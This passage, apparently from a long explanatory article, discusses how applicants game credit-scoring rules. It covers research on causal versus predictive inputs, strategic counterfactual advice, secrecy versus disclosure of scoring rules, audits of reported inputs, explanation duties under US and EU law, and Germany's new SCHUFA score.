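If people raised X_M by only 1, the rule that uses all three inputs would still be the best, with an error of 0.44.

Kühne and colleagues prove that for any given set of changes to the inputs, a stable-blanket rule predicts at least as well as one based on causes alone. This also holds when people choose their changes in response to the rule, provided they only want a better score for the least effort. If they have other aims, the rule based on causes can predict better. The stable blanket can also leave out useful inputs. In one of the paper's examples it contains no inputs, so the rule gives everybody a 50 per cent chance, although an excluded input would predict the outcome correctly more often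 than not, whatever people did.

The test on real data used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source and a pair of sensors at each of three positions. Each pair had one infrared and one visible-light sensor. Each rule predicted a yes-or-no result calculated from the first infrared sensor. A program in the role of the scored person tried to lower the prediction by altering the third pair of sensors, choosing from up to 49 settings. It succeeded only against the rule that used every input. That rule also made the largest errors when the program had many settings to choose from.

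A rule based on the light source alone was steady but less accurate than one that also used the second pair of sensors. According to the obvious causal diagram of the tunnel, the second pair should have added nothing. Kühne and colleagues suspect that something missing from the diagram, such as background light, affected all the sensors. They found the better set of inputs without a diagram, using a statistical method that compared three sets of conditions and kept the inputs whose relationship to the result stayed the same.

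The measurements were real, but they came from a box of sensors, not from borrowers. If the obvious diagram was wrong for that box, a lender's diagram of household finances is unlikely to be right. The statistical method also has a weakness in credit. Card utilisation may have predicted default equally well in every past year because nobody had yet tried to game it, in which case the method would keep it as a predictor.

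Scorers do drop inputs. After site owners stuffed the keywords tag, a hidden list of search terms, with irrelevant words, Google stopped using it to rank web pages. But FICO's plan to drop authorised-user accounts drew warnings that it might violate Regulation B.

### What a causal rule gains and loses

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, split a rule's loss after people respond into three parts:

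loss = information left out + relationships that changed + unavoidable uncertainty

In the table above, all the error in the rule based on X_C comes from the information it leaves out. The rule that uses all the inputs has the smallest error at first, but that error then rises by 1.00 because X_M no longer indicates what it did before. Góis and colleagues prove that the middle term is zero for the best causal rule and has no upper limit for a rule that uses all the inputs. The lack of a limit may matter less for a lender. Their measure of loss penalises confident mistakes very heavily, whereas the error rate of a lender that only says yes or no cannot exceed 100%.

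They also describe conditions under which a causal rule makes no mistakes. Suppose people repay if their income plus help from their family comes to at least £30,000, and the help, which the lender cannot see, is either nothing or £10,000. People who earn at least £30,000 always repay, those who earn less than £20,000 never do, and those in between repay only if their family helps. The lender sets its threshold at an income of £30,000. If everyone in between raises their income to that level, every accepted borrower repays and every refused applicant would have defaulted. The threshold also stays accurate if people become willing to make more effort to raise their income.

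This is a lot to ask of applicants. Someone who earns £21,000 and has family help would have repaid anyway, but now has to find another £9,000 a year. If they can't, the lender refuses a good borrower. In real lending, there is also no income level that guarantees repayment.

When a lender starts to allow for people's responses, fewer of them usually get loans, so applicants as a group lose if getting the loan is all that matters to them. But default hurts borrowers too. Góis and colleagues show that applicants gain on average if

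harm from one default > (extra effort + value of a loan × loans lost) / defaults avoided

Suppose a loan is worth 1 to a borrower. A stricter rule leads 10 people who would have gamed and defaulted to improve and repay instead. It also refuses loans to 10 others who would have defaulted and to 5 good borrowers, and applicants' extra effort adds up to 5. The rule prevents 20 defaults. In exchange, applicants lose 15 in loans and 5 in effort, which is 1 per default prevented. Applicants therefore gain on average if a default harms a borrower by more than the loan is worth, though the 5 good borrowers lose either way.

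Góis and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial data and on partly artificial data with real inputs. The best rule used the non-causal input when simulated applicants were willing to make only small changes, but gave it less weight, and eventually none, as they became willing to make larger ones. A lender therefore needs to know how much people will game before it gives up useful inputs. In Kenya, people gamed the ordinary rule much less than the researchers' model had predicted.

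### Choosing which advice to give

A lender can keep its inputs and choose its advice more carefully. The usual methods recommend the easiest change that wins approval. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) instead consider every change an applicant would be willing to make for the loan, and recommend the one after which the applicant is most likely to repay.

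In the earlier example of 400 applicants, a loan is worth 1 and each point costs 0.01. For an applicant who scores 550, the least costly advice is to reach the bar of 600, which costs 0.50 and leaves a 50 per cent chance of repayment. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's lender would recommend 640, which costs 0.90 and raises the chance to 90 per cent. The applicant would still gain from the loan, but only by 0.10 instead of 0.50.

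This deals with Fokkema and colleagues' objection that advice only gets people as far as the threshold. However, the threshold is still 600, and the lender has not mentioned it. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that the harder change probably serves the applicant better in the long run, because it makes default less likely. A lender that agreed could describe both options and explain the difference.

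In a second version, the lender chooses its approvals and its advice together. It may then refuse an applicant who scores 610 and is already profitable, with a 60 per cent chance of repaying, because it expects the refusal to lead them to raise their score to 640. A creditworthy applicant then has to wait and spend 0.30 so that the lender can earn more.

Both versions limit the number of different explanations, since anyone who collected enough of them could reconstruct the lender's rule. Finding the best set within that limit is NP-hard. But if the rule is fixed, a lender that adds explanations one at a time, each time choosing the one that most raises its expected profit, gets at least 63 per cent of the best possible profit. If the lender also chooses the rule, a similar method guarantees at least 37 per cent.

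The tests used loans that the American company LendingClub made between 2007 and 2018, and records of a bank's credit card customers. Both versions earned the simulated lender more than giving the advice that was easiest to follow or giving none. In the loan data, many people became much more likely to repay under either version. In the card data, most people did not improve under the first version, partly because they could not erase past missed payments. A large share of them improved only under the second version, with its extra refusals.

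Applicants might share their explanations with each other, so Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez let some of them see a second explanation, picked at random, and follow whichever suited them better. The lender kept a clear advantage even when such sharing was common. Limiting the method to 32 explanations for the card customers made it concentrate on people aged 25 to 59 and ignore those over 60. Requiring explanations for every age group spread the improvement more evenly.

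These results assume that people who change their inputs become as likely to repay as people who already had those inputs. Getting a higher card limit, for example, doesn't make anyone more likely to repay, so advising a larger increase only makes people do more work. Choosing advice for its effect on repayment, as in improvement-focused recourse, works only if the lender knows which changes affect repayment.

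### Keeping the rule secret

Evidence from Colombia and Kenya supports keeping scoring rules secret. In Colombia, welfare scores began to bunch below the cut-off after officials learned the formula, and in Kenya, disclosure made the ordinary rule less accurate. But people still try to game a secret rule by responding to what they think it is, and their mistakes can harm the scorer as well as themselves.

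*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models a lender that scores applicants one at a time and adjusts its rule when it makes a mistake. Applicants respond to the current rule if the lender reveals it. Otherwise they respond to a weighted average of past rules, as students do when universities publish only earlier years' cut-off scores. The latest past rule has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on.

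In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the lender's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ) or by k, depending on the circumstances. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10. The factor k is the largest number of different starting points from which people can reach the same set of inputs.

Applicants with long memories keep responding to the lender's old rules after it corrects them. An applicant who knows that no change within reach will bring approval leaves their inputs alone, so the lender sees the original inputs. But an applicant who has to guess may change them anyway. The lender then sees inputs that could have come from any of k starting points, so it learns less from its mistake.

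The theorem compares worst cases, so it does not show that secrecy usually backfires. It also assumes that the lender learns the true outcome for every applicant, but a real lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. The theorem applies only where people know the past rules, so a lender that has never published a rule may be in a better position.

Keeping a scoring rule secret can harm people who have to guess what it rewards. In Kenya, participants who had to guess moved in the rewarded direction well under half the time. They lost only a few cents, but a borrower who closes an old card to look careful may lose points for years under a score that rewards old accounts. Secrecy is also least effective against the people it is meant to stop. A fraudster with 30 SIM cards can work out a rule by trial and error, and a loan officer can try different figures until the loan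 goes through, while an ordinary applicant may get one attempt every few months.

A lender can also disclose part of its rule. Shao and colleagues list several methods researchers have studied, including publishing a set of possible rules that contains the real one, adding randomness, and giving feedback of limited accuracy. Counterfactual explanations are another, since each reveals one set of inputs the lender would accept.

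### Checking what people report

Checks act directly against misreporting. Suppose a false input is worth b to an applicant if the lender misses it and costs them a penalty F if the lender catches it, and the lender checks a share p of applications. If a check always finds the lie, lying does not pay when

p ≥ b / (b + F)

If a false income is worth £500 and the penalty (F) is £2,000, the lender has to check 20 per cent of applications to deter lying. At £15 a check, that costs £3 per applicant. But if the lender does nothing more than refuse the loan when it finds a lie, F is zero and it has to check every application, because an applicant loses nothing by trying.

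Checking reported information can also burden honest people. According to the FTC, Dun & Bradstreet rejected some of its customers' payment references because of gaps in a supplier's file. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's national federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), describes someone who asked the credit bureau SCHUFA to correct how long they had lived at their address. SCHUFA offered to do so only if they provided an official certificate, which they would have to pay for.

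Neither case shows how much false reporting the checks prevented. A lender could measure this by telling randomly chosen groups of applicants that it checks 5, 20 or 50 per cent of applications, and then checking that share of each group. If the groups told to expect more checks report lower incomes and default less often at the same score, the checks have deterred false reports. The lender should also count how many honest applicants give up because they cannot find a document.

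Even thorough checks do not stop gaming with true inputs. A borrower can actually get a higher card limit or be added to a stranger's account, and a company that cuts research actually has the higher earnings it reports. Rating agencies deal with some of these cases by adjusting company accounts, which requires them to judge what a true figure means. Checks also have to cover whoever enters the data. If a bank verifies payslips but lets its loan officers re-enter figures without limit, the officers can still game the score. The bank could start by checking the loans that took several attempts, since those defaulted more often.

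### Duties to explain

In many places, lenders cannot keep everything secret. American law requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit, and Kühne and colleagues cite a 2022 CFPB circular on these notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. An applicant given a reason such as "balances too high" learns what counted against them, but not how far the balances would have to fall or whether they would then get the loan.

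People in the European Union have a right to understandable information about how a score works, but for a long time this right was hard to use in Germany. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, treated the formula and weights in SCHUFA's score as trade secrets. Blasek (2025) describes how a refused applicant could get no information about the score from the bank and only general information from the bureau, which argued that it had made no automated decision of its own.

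In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a score counts as an automated decision if it largely determines whether a company agrees to a contract. According to vzbv, the person scored can then demand a human review, put their own case and contest the result. Companies also cannot simply cite trade secrets, and in a dispute they must disclose the relevant information.

German courts are still working out when people have a right to a fuller explanation of their score. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on the cases of four people who wanted more information from SCHUFA. Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the right depends on whether a company bases its decision largely on the score. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) adds that a court in Dresden must rehear the four cases. This is awkward for applicants because, unlike the company, they usually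 do not know how much it relied on the score.

A new German law on scoring also took effect in November 2026. Schaaf (2026) reports in *Schufa* that since 20 November SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most.

All these duties concern explaining a decision the lender has already made. An explanation can be complete and correct but still not help the applicant, as when someone learns that they lost points because their oldest card is only two years old. To guarantee that advice will work for the next decision, a lender would have to honour its current rule while the applicant acts. If "work" also means that the applicant can afford the loan, the lender needs to know what causes repayment. It cannot learn that by reading its own model, although doing so can be enough to meet a duty to explain.

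### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. According to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, a score that people can calculate themselves starts on 17 March 2026. SCHUFA says that the score ranges from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria, and that consumers and companies see the same number for the first time. The previous method used about 250 data points according to PwC Legal, or about 100 according to Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026).

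Missed payments matter most. PwC Legal lists the points for this criterion:

| Payment record | Points |
|---|---|
| No missed payments on record | 264 |
| Debt settled two years ago | 152 |
| Debt settled one year ago | 135 |
| Debt just settled | 100 |
| Debt still unsettled | No score at all |

The advice drawn from the table is fairly good. Someone with an unpaid debt can get a score again by settling it, and after that they can only wait. Settling a debt is a real change, although a borrower who empties their savings to do it may be less able to pay the next bill.

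Other criteria include the age of a person's oldest credit card and how long they have lived at their address. These are hard to fake, and nobody can make a card older quickly, so SCHUFA can publish them without inviting the kind of gaming seen in Colombia. But they reward people for keeping old cards and not moving. Suppose someone keeps an old card that costs €60 a year because switching to a free one would lower their score. They keep the higher score but have €60 a year less to repay a loan.

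Complaints that vzbv collected from consumer advice centres between March and May 2026 suggest that some people face this choice. People said they felt forced to consider their score before switching provider or signing a contract. One complained of losing points for changing to cheaper suppliers, and another reported a score of 695 with no debts and more than €300,000 in available funds. Biallo (2026) reports that, according to SCHUFA, age is not an input, but a 22-year-old objected that the score penalised short histories, which young people can hardly avoid.

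These are striking cases that advisers chose to write up, and vzbv warns that they cannot show how common such problems are. They also record how people felt, but not how many kept a card or cancelled a move. Most people may not have reacted at all. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a survey from the time of the launch in which most Germans had never looked up their score and barely understood how it worked.

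Someone who raises their public score may find that it makes no difference. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25 per cent of the companies that had used its older industry scores were using the new one, and that SCHUFA expects about 50 per cent of all customers to use it by the end of 2026. Hesse reports that the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that SCHUFA also has other models, including a separate score for mortgages. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request, and that SCHUFA denies being less open than it claims. A consumer can therefore calculate the public score exactly and still not know which score a particular bank will use.

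The slow changeover would at least make a good test possible. SCHUFA knows who looked up their score, when each company switched, and who later missed payments. Researchers could check whether people kept old cards and accounts for longer after March 2026, especially people just below a better grade. They could then compare people who had a given score before the launch with people who had the same score after it. If the later group defaulted more often, and the economy had not become worse, publishing the formula would have made the score less informative. If the later group defaulted less often, some people may have used what they learned to manage their finances better.
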